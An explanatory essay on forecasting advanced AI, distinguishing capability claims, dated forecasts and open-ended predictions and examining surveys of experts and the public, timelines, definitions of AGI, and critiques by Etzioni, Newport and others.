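# Separating the question of whether advanced AI will ever be built from the question of what AI can do soon

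## Three kinds of statement about the future of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a text, playing chess or proving a theorem. Researchers have argued since the field began in the 1950s over how far this can go. Some expect machines to match people at every kind of intellectual work and then surpass them. Others think this is remote, impossible or too vague to argue about. The argument reached a wide public in late 2022, when the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Such a model has learned from a vast body of text to predict which words come next, which enables it to answer questions and write essays or computer code.

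People who argue about the future of AI make three kinds of statement, often together. A *capability claim* is about what AI systems can or cannot do now. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who used to lead AI research at Meta, made one in April 2026. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told his audience that today's systems fool people into thinking they are smart because they manipulate language.

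A *dated forecast* is a prediction that a particular kind of AI will be built before a given year, usually with a probability. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". The philosopher Toby Ord quotes this line in his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought.

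An *open-ended prediction* names the kind of AI but gives no date. The Next Web (2024) quotes an example from LeCun: "Eventually, machines will surpass human intelligence… it's gonna take a while though."

The three kinds of statement are settled in different ways. Anyone with access to a system can check a capability claim today by giving the system the task. A dated forecast can be checked when its year arrives. Waiting cannot refute an open-ended prediction, because the machine might still be built later. Only a demonstration that nobody can build it, or the end of all attempts, would do that. Some open-ended predictions are worth little as a result, but they can still be informative. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the physicist Leo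 Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939. Szilard was right about what was coming, but he could not have known that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

The three kinds of statement are only partly independent. Suppose a critic says that today's systems cannot run a company unsupervised, an executive says that AI as capable as a person will exist by 2030, and a philosopher says that it will exist some day. The critic could be the only one who is right, if AI never becomes that capable. So could the philosopher, if today's systems can already run a company but AI as capable as a person doesn't arrive until 2070. The executive cannot be the only one who is right, because AI that exists by 2030 also makes the philosopher right. A dated forecast can come true while the open-ended prediction fails only if the forecast is negative ("no such machine before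 2035") or concerns less capable AI. The probability that a given kind of AI ever arrives is therefore at least as high as the probability that it arrives by a particular year, and it can be much higher.

LeCun's position shows that one person can consistently hold views of all three kinds. He has a low opinion of current systems. He believes that human-level machine intelligence is possible but doubts that language models will reach it, according to Columbia Engineering. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that at a summit in India that year, he questioned whether anything far beyond human level would arrive soon. That remark is about timing, but it can't be scored without a specific year.

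### AGI, superintelligence and the threshold

The machine in these predictions is usually called *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Definitions differ, and the differences matter for forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Some of that 69-year gap is reasonable, since full automation also requires businesses to put the machines to work. But anyone who quotes one of these years as "when experts expect AGI" has chosen between definitions that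 give very different dates, without saying so.

A *threshold* is the test that a system must pass for a prediction to count as fulfilled. Without one, the standard tends to change over time. In the early 1990s, many experts thought that playing chess at grandmaster level would take human-like intelligence, according to National Geographic. After IBM's computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion in 1996, people stopped treating chess as a test of such intelligence.

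LeCun says he hates the term AGI because human intelligence is itself highly specialised. In the Forethought essay, Ord defends the term by comparing AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers cannot say at which step they entered the cloud, but in the valley they could still sensibly plan for being in it and above it. Ord thinks AI has already reached the cloud's hazy edge: in February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that the best current systems qualify as AGI. The comparison is a fair defence of using the term for planning, but it is less help in settling a bet, so a forecast using the term also needs a threshold.

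Beyond AGI is *superintelligence*, AI far better than the best humans at practically all cognitive work. It needs its own forecast. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the gap between AGI and a machine that could advance technology by a century in one year, given laboratories and factories. He puts a 25% chance on a gap of under two years, 50% on under ten and 75% on under fifty. On those numbers, someone could predict the exact year of AGI and still be wrong about superintelligence by decades.

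### Timelines

In this debate, a person's *timeline* is a probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches a given threshold. For example, in 2021 Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes summarised a survey of AI experts as implying about a 20% probability of advanced AI by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. The 20% figure is a *short-run probability*, the chance of reaching the threshold within the next stated period. The 70% figure is a *long-run probability*, the chance of reaching it within a very long period, or ever. The figures also yield a *hazard rate*, the chance of reaching the threshold in the next period if it has not been reached already. If 2036 passes without advanced AI, 80 points of probability remain, of which 30 lie before 2060, so the hazard for those 24 years is 30/80, or 37.5%. The 30% left after 2100 includes both the chance that advanced AI arrives later and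 the chance that it never does, and these figures don't show how large each is.

Newspapers prefer a single year, but a single year can badly misrepresent a timeline. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes his distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Ord's summary for Forethought, the most likely single year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenth of the distribution, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Someone could therefore accurately report either that his most likely year is 2028 or that he thinks it may take until after 2050. Ord's own distribution is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that doubles the rate of scientific progress.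 It is wider still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred.

The mathematician I. J. Good separated the two probabilities in one sentence, written around 1960, which Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 13 and 30 years, if anyone managed it within the next hundred years, which Good thought "odds on". The guess about timing therefore applies only if the machine arrives within the century. Suppose, for illustration, that "odds on" meant 60%, and that Good gave an 80% chance of the machine arriving between the 13th and the 30th year if it arrived within the century. Then the chance of a machine in those years was 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, and the chance of none in the whole century was 40%. The 30 years ended around 1990 with no such machine, but the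 century has more than thirty years left.

### The account in *Making AI Inevitable*

Informed people look at the same AI systems and predict very different timelines. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that this dispute is largely philosophical, about the history and future of technology, and much less about the systems themselves. They sort the disputants into two camps.

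*Transformationalists* hold that AGI is on the horizon and will change society profoundly, for good or ill. Strong transformationalists think this is inevitable. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that a runaway point in technology, the "singularity", was more certain than how it would happen. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later proposed a mechanism. Any single technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-curve, but the next one builds on it and climbs more steeply, so the total keeps growing exponentially. Weak transformationalists claim only that the outcome is likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom says it depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and he guarantees neither.

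The *skeptics* are a more varied group. Weak skeptics extrapolate from trends as Kurzweil does, but they fit different curves. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that what looks like an exponential is the middle stretch of one large S-curve. His method can also produce bad forecasts. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately stopped his estimate of AI's effects at ten years.

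Fisher and Severini say that everyone in the dispute must answer three questions, openly or by assumption, and that science cannot prove any of the answers. The first is whether non-biological intelligence is possible and whether we would recognize it. The philosopher John Searle held that intelligence grows out of biology; the reply is that transistors might act as neurons in a simulated brain. The second is what time frame suits a prediction, with choices ranging from Acemoglu's ten years to Kurzweil's curve, which starts at the Big Bang. The third is what path technology will follow, which they approach by comparing the growth of bottlenecks with the growth of innovations. If bottlenecks grow faster, technology stagnates; if the two keep pace, it advances steadily; if innovations grow faster, each makes the next one easier and progress keeps accelerating. Economists' 2020 estimate that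 research productivity halves about every 13 years gives the skeptics solid support on this point.

Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden, because anyone who says AGI is on the horizon must hold that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that historical patterns persist over the long term, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They also warn that people who believe AGI is inevitable race to be first, and that if it does become inevitable, this belief will be a large part of the reason.

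The burden is real, but it falls mostly on people who forecast a date. Someone who predicts that AGI will arrive some day has to assume that it is possible and that people will keep trying to build it. They don't have to assume exponential growth, because steady progress would also get there, only later. Fisher and Severini leave this distinction out. Their transformationalist expects AGI soon, so a person who expects it in two hundred years has no obvious camp, and LeCun doesn't fit well in either camp. The skeptic camp has the same problem. If Searle's argument is sound, the long-run probability of AGI is zero, whereas Acemoglu's caution implies no particular long-run probability. How dangerous people think AI is also doesn't determine when they expect AGI. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi writes as someone who wants to reduce existential risk from AI, but argues against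 confidence that AGI will come within ten years.

They also leave out, by design, most of the evidence about what AI systems can do. This is a drawback because timelines change when systems improve. The median of 2047 in the survey of AI researchers was 13 years earlier than the answer to the same question one year before, and people do not revise their philosophy of history that fast. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Stefan Schubert (2026) similarly observes that the debate long lacked empirical grounding, and doubts that a conservative reading of the evidence still favours long timelines. On the other hand, Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on definitions, as Fisher and Severini would expect. Their thesis probably holds better the further ahead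 one looks, because people can use measurements to argue about the next five years but must rely mostly on their view of history for the next two centuries.

### How "long" came to mean what "short" used to mean

The everyday terms "short timelines" and "long timelines" can also mislead, as Helen Toner (2025), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps within 10 or 20 years. This was a bold claim then, and Toner cites a 2016 post that spent 8,500 words arguing that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%. People with "long timelines" replied that they saw no evidence that very advanced AI would arrive any time soon, say in the next 30 years.

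Since then, people have kept the labels "short" and "long" timelines but changed the dates they refer to. In the Forethought essay, Ord's example of someone with long timelines is the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045, about 20 years from when he gave it. A decade earlier, 20 years would have been a short timeline. Toner has since said more broadly that people once expected AGI in many decades and now mostly expect it in the next few years to 20 years. The remark comes from an interview for an *MIT Technology Review* article that Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reproduces in part.

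Timelines may not have shortened for people in general. One reader of Toner's essay objected that they had shortened in the tech circles Toner knows, and recalled a room of computational physicists who laughed aloud when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them. Timelines also lengthened during 2025 before shortening again in early 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice.

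Toner also notes that some people with long timelines used to dismiss AGI as science fiction that would never be built, while others only expected it later. The first group put the long-run probability of AGI near zero, and the second may have put it quite high. A listener therefore can't tell from the phrase "long timelines" which year the speaker has in mind, or whether the speaker expects AGI at all.

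### The order of examination

A claim about future AI is easiest to judge in a fixed order. The first step is to identify which of the three kinds it is, because replies in public debate so often address a different kind. The second is to write the claim out in full, with its threshold, its probability and any date. The next two questions are whether anyone could build such a machine at all, and whether anyone would, given the cost and the chance that governments or events get in the way. Together, the answers determine the long-run probability. The next step is to consider what current systems can do and how fast they are improving, which bears mainly on the short-run probability. When news arrives, each probability should change only as much as the news bears on it, which for one of them may be hardly at all. The last step is to score old predictions by their original wording.

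## How critics and proponents talk past each other

In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to find out when experts expected superintelligence. On his behalf, the professional society AAAI sent one anonymous question to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives to people with a long record of significant work in AI. The question quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and continued: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives their answers as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

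| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni presented this in *MIT Technology Review* as reassuring. According to his article's subtitle, few of "the people who should really know" believe that AI is a threat to humanity. Nobody had asked the fellows about threats, so he relied on their forecasts of when superintelligence would arrive. He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which meant that 74 of the 80 fellows had either placed superintelligence beyond that horizon or ruled it out.

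Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who considers superintelligent AI a serious danger, was one of the 54 fellows who chose "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Etzioni had in effect counted Russell's answer as evidence against Russell's own view. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell replied that by the same reasoning people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that Bostrom, whom Etzioni had criticised, agreed with the fellows about timing. When Bostrom surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied thought a 50% chance of human-level AI was over 25 years away, and Bostrom thought the typical answers still put too little weight on late dates. More than half also saw at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or catastrophic.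 The two sides therefore largely agreed about when superintelligence would come but disagreed about whether a danger more than 25 years away deserves attention now, which Etzioni's survey did not cover.

Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni could have chosen the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", adding the 7.5% and the 67.5%. That headline makes the point well, but it would have been a bad one too. A fellow who thought superintelligence 60% likely to arrive at some time could not give that answer, and would probably have picked a date without thinking it inevitable. The answers are equally imprecise about timing. Someone whose best guess was 2045 would have chosen "more than 25 years" while perhaps giving a 40% chance of arrival before 2041, when the 25 years run out. The survey recorded only one best guess per person, so it doesn't show how likely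 the fellows thought superintelligence was in the short run or the long run.

Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016 and apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said the three of them agreed that personal attacks were wrong, that claims about AI risk needed data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. On their remaining differences, he wrote that "time will tell". He did not defend the step from "more than 25 years" to "no threat". He had less need to than it seemed, because he had told the online magazine Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about in "the 50-year-plus, 100-year-plus time frame". He objected to the suggestion that it was urgent, but Bostrom's book never suggested this and said that its argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near.

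Even after the correction, Nature World News (2016) presented Etzioni's interpretation as the survey's finding. It told readers that more than 60% of the respondents did not expect superintelligent AI "in the foreseeable future", and explained that this meant beyond 25 years. Someone who posted a link to another of his articles, in a thread titled *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, summed up his view as "AGI won't happen, at least not any time soon". The claim that AGI won't happen needs different evidence from the claim that it won't happen soon, but a reader who has evidence only for the second can easily come away believing the first. One reply attributed Etzioni's opinion to motivated thinking without asking which of the two claims he believed.

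### Newport's demand for an explanation

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport makes a more demanding criticism in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a response to an interview in which Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why superintelligent machines would kill everyone. Newport objects that Yudkowsky never explained how anyone would build them. He compares this to a talk at a bioethics conference about fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why the speaker thinks anyone will soon be able to clone one, and they would not accept a general feeling that genetics is moving fast as an answer.

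Newport anticipates the usual answer, that people only need to build an AI slightly smarter than themselves, which then builds a smarter one, and so on. He calls this a sleight of hand because it doesn't explain how people would build the first machine. As evidence that such a machine was far off, he wrote that the best coding models struggled to consistently produce anything beyond basic demonstrations. That claim about coding models is out of date, since they now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

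The critics' argument does not depend on any particular weakness in current models. In its strongest form, the argument is that anyone who predicts advanced AI within ten years is committed to some series of steps from present systems to that AI, all of which people can complete in ten years. A forecaster who can't name the steps can't show that they will take ten years rather than fifty. Critics can make this argument to any forecaster at any time, because they can replace a weakness that models have overcome with something models still can't do.

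Newport's demand for an explanation is strongest against dated forecasts, though a forecaster can partly meet it with a measured trend, since trends sometimes continue without anyone knowing how. It is much weaker against open-ended predictions. Dafoe and Russell cite Lord Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. On the day of Rutherford's remark, nobody could have given the explanation Newport asks for, yet the first bomb was only twelve years away. The case shows that an invention can be near even when nobody can explain how it will be achieved. But one well-chosen case doesn't show that such surprises are common, and people forget most of the inventions that never came.

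Newport himself moves between the two kinds of prediction. His imagined audience asks why the speaker thinks cloning will happen *soon*, and he ends by saying he will worry about paddocks once someone convinces him that cloning is close. But he describes the AI safety world as believing that superintelligence is inevitable, which doesn't specify when it will arrive.

In a comment under Newport's essay, an AI safety researcher who shares his low opinion of language models asked him to choose among three positions: superintelligence is impossible, it is possible but almost certainly more than 20 years away, or it could well come within 20 years but is still odd to discuss. The researcher thinks the first is wrong because the human brain already does what language models can't, by some process that people could in principle run on chips. He thinks the second is overconfident because 20 years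 leaves time for several new approaches to AI. The third makes little sense to him because people routinely plan 20 years ahead for pensions and infrastructure. He would also change Newport's analogy. If tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and the sceptics among them expected it in 15 years instead of five, he thinks it would be sensible to discuss fences to contain it.

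Another commenter was less impressed, objecting that mind reading ought to be possible too if the brain is a physical system, yet nobody appears to be close to it. That is a fair warning against going from "possible" to "within 20 years". The same commenter noticed that Newport's demand is most damaging to Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal to stop people from building more powerful language models now, on the grounds that the next one could turn out to be superintelligent. Such a halt would take away something people are close to having, which a ban on superintelligence alone would not, so the case for it depends heavily on how near the danger is. A person who only wants researchers to study the problem can rely on the open-ended prediction, but anyone who wants a halt this year needs at least an appreciable short-run probability and should give the kind of account Newport is asking for.

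### What the behaviour of companies shows

Other critics point to what AI companies do. They argue that a firm that expected to have superintelligence in a few years would not put its engineers to work on selling advertisements in a chatbot. This argument is appealing because it requires no technical knowledge, and because what a company does is usually better evidence of its beliefs than what it says in interviews.

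People who expect superintelligence soon reply that a company trying to build it first might well sell advertisements. Each new generation of models costs far more to train than the last. Investors who don't believe in superintelligence will still fund a company for its measurable revenue, so the company has to show them some. Managers are also uncertain about superintelligence. Assigning a few hundred engineers to ordinary products costs relatively little and protects the company if progress stalls, or if several firms reach the goal together and competition drives prices down.

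The strength of the advertisements as evidence depends on how likely a firm close to superintelligence would be to sell them. Suppose an observer gives a company a 20% chance of being within three years of superintelligence, and thinks a company further away would sell advertisements with 90% probability. If a company that close would sell them with only 20% probability, seeing the advertisements should lower the observer's estimate from 20% to about 5%. But if the reply is right and the probability is more like 70%, the estimate should fall only to about 16%. The reply seems mostly right, at least for firms that depend on outside money, so the advertisements are weak evidence.

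If proponents explain a company's decision to sell advertisements by its need to impress investors, they should accept that the same need may also explain some of its confident talk and spending on data centres, which makes both weaker evidence that superintelligence is near. Critics can be just as selective, counting hiring as proof that AI can't do the work and cost-cutting as proof that the business is failing. A company's behaviour reveals at most what its managers believe about the next few years. If a firm sells advertisements because it doesn't expect AGI until 2060, its decision is not evidence that AGI will never exist.

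### Moving between "soon" and "eventually"

Critics of AI companies often accuse them of claiming that AGI is coming soon when that is convenient, then falling back on the weaker claim that it will come eventually when challenged. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this pattern the *motte and bailey*, after a type of castle whose occupants lived in a pleasant courtyard and withdrew to a cramped tower when attackers came.

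A founder might tell investors that AGI will arrive by 2028 and that only those who invest now will share in it. If 2028 passes without AGI, the founder can say that hardly any serious person doubts it will come eventually. Both statements may be sincere, and the second may be true, but the investors paid a price based on the first. Arguments that AGI will come eventually cannot justify that price. A campaigner who goes from "this will happen one day" to "we have months to act" makes the same mistake, though for a better cause.

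Falling back on "eventually" after a missed date is sometimes legitimate. Someone who always said that AGI was likely this century, and also guessed 2028, can reasonably keep most of the first opinion when the guess fails. But they should drop the urgency that rested on the guess and acknowledge having made it. If their warnings have repeatedly failed to come true, it is reasonable to ask them to put the next one in writing.

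Proponents also blur the two claims when they count supporters. The blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* sets a list of prestigious researchers against another writer's rival list. To qualify, a researcher must have made several strong statements in support of "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". Because of the "and/or", someone who fears superintelligence but expects it in the next century qualifies, as does someone who expects it within ten years. The list is good evidence that respectable people take the risk seriously, which was its main purpose, but it doesn't show how many of them thought superintelligence was near.

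Newport thinks the release of ChatGPT caused a similar slide. He says that people worried about AI went from asking what would happen *if* superintelligence existed to asking what would happen *when* it did. He offers this as his best guess about their psychology. It is a sound warning, because one successful chatbot cannot show that a much more capable machine is inevitable, but it is doubtful as history. More than six years before ChatGPT, three quarters of the fellows in Etzioni's survey had already answered the "when" question with a date, and most of them were not part of any movement. ChatGPT is more likely to have changed how soon people expected superintelligence, which a new product can reasonably do.

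### Ambiguity or bad faith?

The fullest academic version of the accusation is *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, by Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) of the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya. He defines "deep hype" as overpromising that extends into an undefined future, so that hardly anyone can check the promises in the present. With ordinary hype, people are promised a product and disappointed fairly quickly. Promoters describe AGI as imminent when they want investment and light regulation, and as distant and uncertain the rest of the time, which he argues lets them escape short-term accountability while still attracting money and attention. He also says their changing timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition.

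His evidence is a series of dated statements. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. A month later Dario Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later. In January 2025 Altman said OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and that June Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's CEO, said it would begin to happen in 2030.

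These quotations don't show much shifting. They come from four people, and their disagreement doesn't mean that any of them changed their story. Only Altman appears twice, and he was talking first about superintelligence and then about AGI. The dates are also fairly close together. If "a few thousand" days means between two and five thousand, Altman's remark refers to some time between 2030 and 2038. Legg's forecast fits the theory worst, since he gave a probability and a year 17 years ahead, and anyone can check it in 2028. Amodei's remark is the best example of the problem, because "as early as 2026 or much later" is compatible with almost anything.

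Even that remark could be honest, because someone with a wide timeline thinks that AGI may be near or far, as Kokotajlo's forecast and its long tail show. Asking for probabilities is the way to tell an honest wide forecast from a convenient one. A speaker who gives 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2045 can give investors and regulators the same numbers. Signs of bad faith would be one person giving different audiences different dates for the same threshold at about the same time, or moving the date whenever a funding round opened, without any new technical evidence. Belsunces Gonçalves mentions the large sums involved, including a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI in April 2025, but he does not compare any speaker's dates with that speaker's fundraising. His examples establish that the industry talks ambiguously about AGI and that this ambiguity can be profitable, but they do not establish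 whether anyone planned it.

The threshold for AGI is also ambiguous. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define achieving AGI as earning $100 billion in profits. Profits are measurable, but a company might earn that much with systems far less capable than a person, or build AGI and earn less.

He also makes an unsupported leap of his own, in the opposite direction from the one he criticises. Early in the paper he says researchers disagree about whether AGI is feasible. Later he says that AGI works as a fiction precisely because it is not technically feasible, but he gives no evidence in between that it is infeasible. When people profit from a prediction, we have reason to discount their word for it, but we then have to judge the prediction on other evidence.

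### Agreement about the present, disagreement about 2030

A survey by Anthropic suggests that showing people what present AI systems can do might not resolve their disagreement about AI's future. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic's own staff mostly the same questions. According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees took part in August 2026, and the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. Yet 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with only 39% of the adults.

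Staff and the public also had very different expectations for their own jobs. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle four fifths or more of what they now do at work, but only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs. The average answers, according to the Korean summary, were 75% of working time for staff and 28% for employed adults. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the increase was about the same size in both groups. The researchers conclude that staff and the public share a rough theory of how AI affects the labour market but assume different AI capabilities.

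When the researchers ran each person's answers through an economic model, the median implied growth rate for the US economy in 2030 was 5.4% for the adults and 17.1% for the staff. Even 5.4% would be extraordinary for a rich country, so it would be wrong to call the public sceptics on this evidence. Some of the other 61% of adults may expect a Nobel-level discovery in 2032 and others may never expect one, but the figures don't distinguish between them. A newspaper that reported "most Americans doubt AI will make great discoveries" would repeat Etzioni's mistake with a different cut-off.

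### Why the confusion lasts

Present systems are easier to picture than those of 2050. Anyone can watch a chatbot fail at something a child could do, or succeed at something they thought impossible, and either experience feels like an answer to whether advanced AI will ever be built. The survey offers some support for this. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff but only 26% of US adults said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Such differences in experience may affect forecasts even among people who would describe current capabilities in the same way. It is a mistake to draw conclusions about all future AI from experience with one current method. The safety researcher who replied to Newport says he has met many people who reason that if language models can't become superintelligent, nothing can.

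Much of the disagreement would disappear if people said what year they had in mind. Etzioni and Russell looked like opponents until Russell disclosed his answer about timing and Etzioni mentioned 50 or 100 years. They then had a narrower disagreement about priorities. Giving a date makes a speaker harder to misunderstand, though some speakers may prefer to stay ambiguous.

Distrust is harder to remove because it is partly justified. Anthropic's staff know more about AI than most people do, but they work for a company that sells it, so a listener may reasonably give their 91% less weight. Still, distrust probably does not explain most of the gap between experts and the public, because experts are almost as distrustful and expect far more from the technology. EMARKETER, a market research firm, reports that 59% of US adults and 55% of AI experts have little or no confidence that American companies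 will develop and use AI responsibly. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026), experts forecast that generative AI would assist with 80% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's estimate was 10%. The comparison is imperfect because confidence that a company will act responsibly is not the same as confidence in its forecasts.

Some people who distrust AI companies still expect AI to have significant effects. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% feared job losses from AI, the most common fear in every state. Many of them presumably expect the technology to work well enough to replace workers. A proponent who mistakes their hostility for doubt about the technology will respond by demonstrating what it can do, which may worry them more.

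Even honest, precise and well-informed speakers would have trouble with open-ended predictions, because waiting cannot refute them. Neither side gets the regular correction that weather forecasters get, so a bad argument can survive for decades. People can, however, agree in advance on nearer events that would count for or against a view. Etzioni tried this in a later article, "How to know if AI is about to destroy civilization". *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises several of his warning signs that AGI is approaching, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and systems that formulate their own learning problems. His choices are debatable. A self-driving car may reveal little about AGI, and the post argues that people would already have had to solve limited versions of the safety problem by the time such cars and AI doctors were in practical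 use. But when sceptics say what would change their minds, the other side knows what evidence to look for.

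## Writing the claim out in full

A complete prediction about AI has four parts: a threshold, a date (or an explicit statement that there isn't one), a probability, and the conditions the speaker is assuming. They fit into one sentence: "If [conditions], there is a [probability] chance that [threshold] is reached by [date]." Few people state predictions this way, so readers usually have to rewrite them in this form themselves.

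1. Copy the speaker's exact words and note when the speaker said them. "Within ten years" means nothing without a starting date.
2. Replace the name of the machine with the test it must pass. Check whether passing means that someone could build the machine, that someone has built it, that businesses use it, or that most people agree it exists. These events can be many years apart.
3. Put a number on words such as "soon" or "probably" only if the speaker gives one somewhere. Otherwise write "not stated".
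4. Look for conditions, such as "if research continues" or "unless governments act".
5. Split off any claim about consequences. "AI will take most jobs by 2035" is a forecast about machines combined with a forecast about employers, and each needs its own probability.

Suppose someone wrote in December 2026 that "AGI is basically five years away". Written out in full, the claim is "There is a [not stated] chance that AGI, by a test [not stated], exists by December 2031." The gaps show what a reader needs to ask. If one reader assumes 50% and another assumes 95%, and AGI doesn't exist by the deadline, they will disagree in 2032 about how wrong the writer was, and neither will be able to show that the other misread the claim.

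### Three meanings of "inevitable"

The word "inevitable" seems to need no rewriting, since it implies a probability of 100% and no date. What it leaves out is the condition. People use it for at least three different claims about a machine:

- *Possible*: no law of nature prevents anyone from building it.
- *Reachable*: if research continues, someone will eventually build it.
- *Unstoppable*: someone will build it whatever governments, companies and voters decide.

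Each claim is stronger than the one above it. An unstoppable machine is also reachable, because if no decision can prevent it, people will build it as long as research continues. A reachable machine is also possible, because nobody can build what physics forbids. The reverse doesn't always hold. A spacecraft that carries people to another star may be possible but not reachable, because centuries of research might never make one affordable. Biologists could probably have cloned a human being by now if they had kept working towards it, so human cloning may be reachable. But it has not been unstoppable so far, because many countries banned the attempt.

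The probabilities have to fall in the same order. If, for illustration, there is a 90% chance that AGI is possible, and an 80% chance that continued research would reach it if it is, then the chance that AGI is reachable is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The chance that it is unstoppable must be lower still, and could be very low. The long-run probability that AGI is built is a separate number, because people may be able to stop research but never choose to. If we assume an 85% chance that research continues for long enough, and no AGI otherwise, that probability is about 61%.

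Someone who calls AGI inevitable may mean any of these numbers. Newport describes the AI safety world as believing that superintelligence is inevitable, but Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the work, which would be pointless if they thought superintelligence was unstoppable. They can only mean that it is reachable. The difference matters most when people use the word "inevitable" to argue against regulation. That argument works only if AGI is unstoppable, and facts such as human brains being physical objects are at best evidence that it is possible.

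### Two questions, 69 years apart

Even carefully worded questions about what looks like the same prediction can get very different answers. The years 2047 and 2116, which Sarma and colleagues cite, come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The paper reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some questions asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others asked about "full automation of labor", which is reached when machines could do the same for every occupation.

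| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |

Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The years are when the average curve reaches 10% or 50%.

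The gap is surprising because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person can also do every job, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the respondents put it 69 years later. Slow adoption by businesses should not account for any of the gap, since both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

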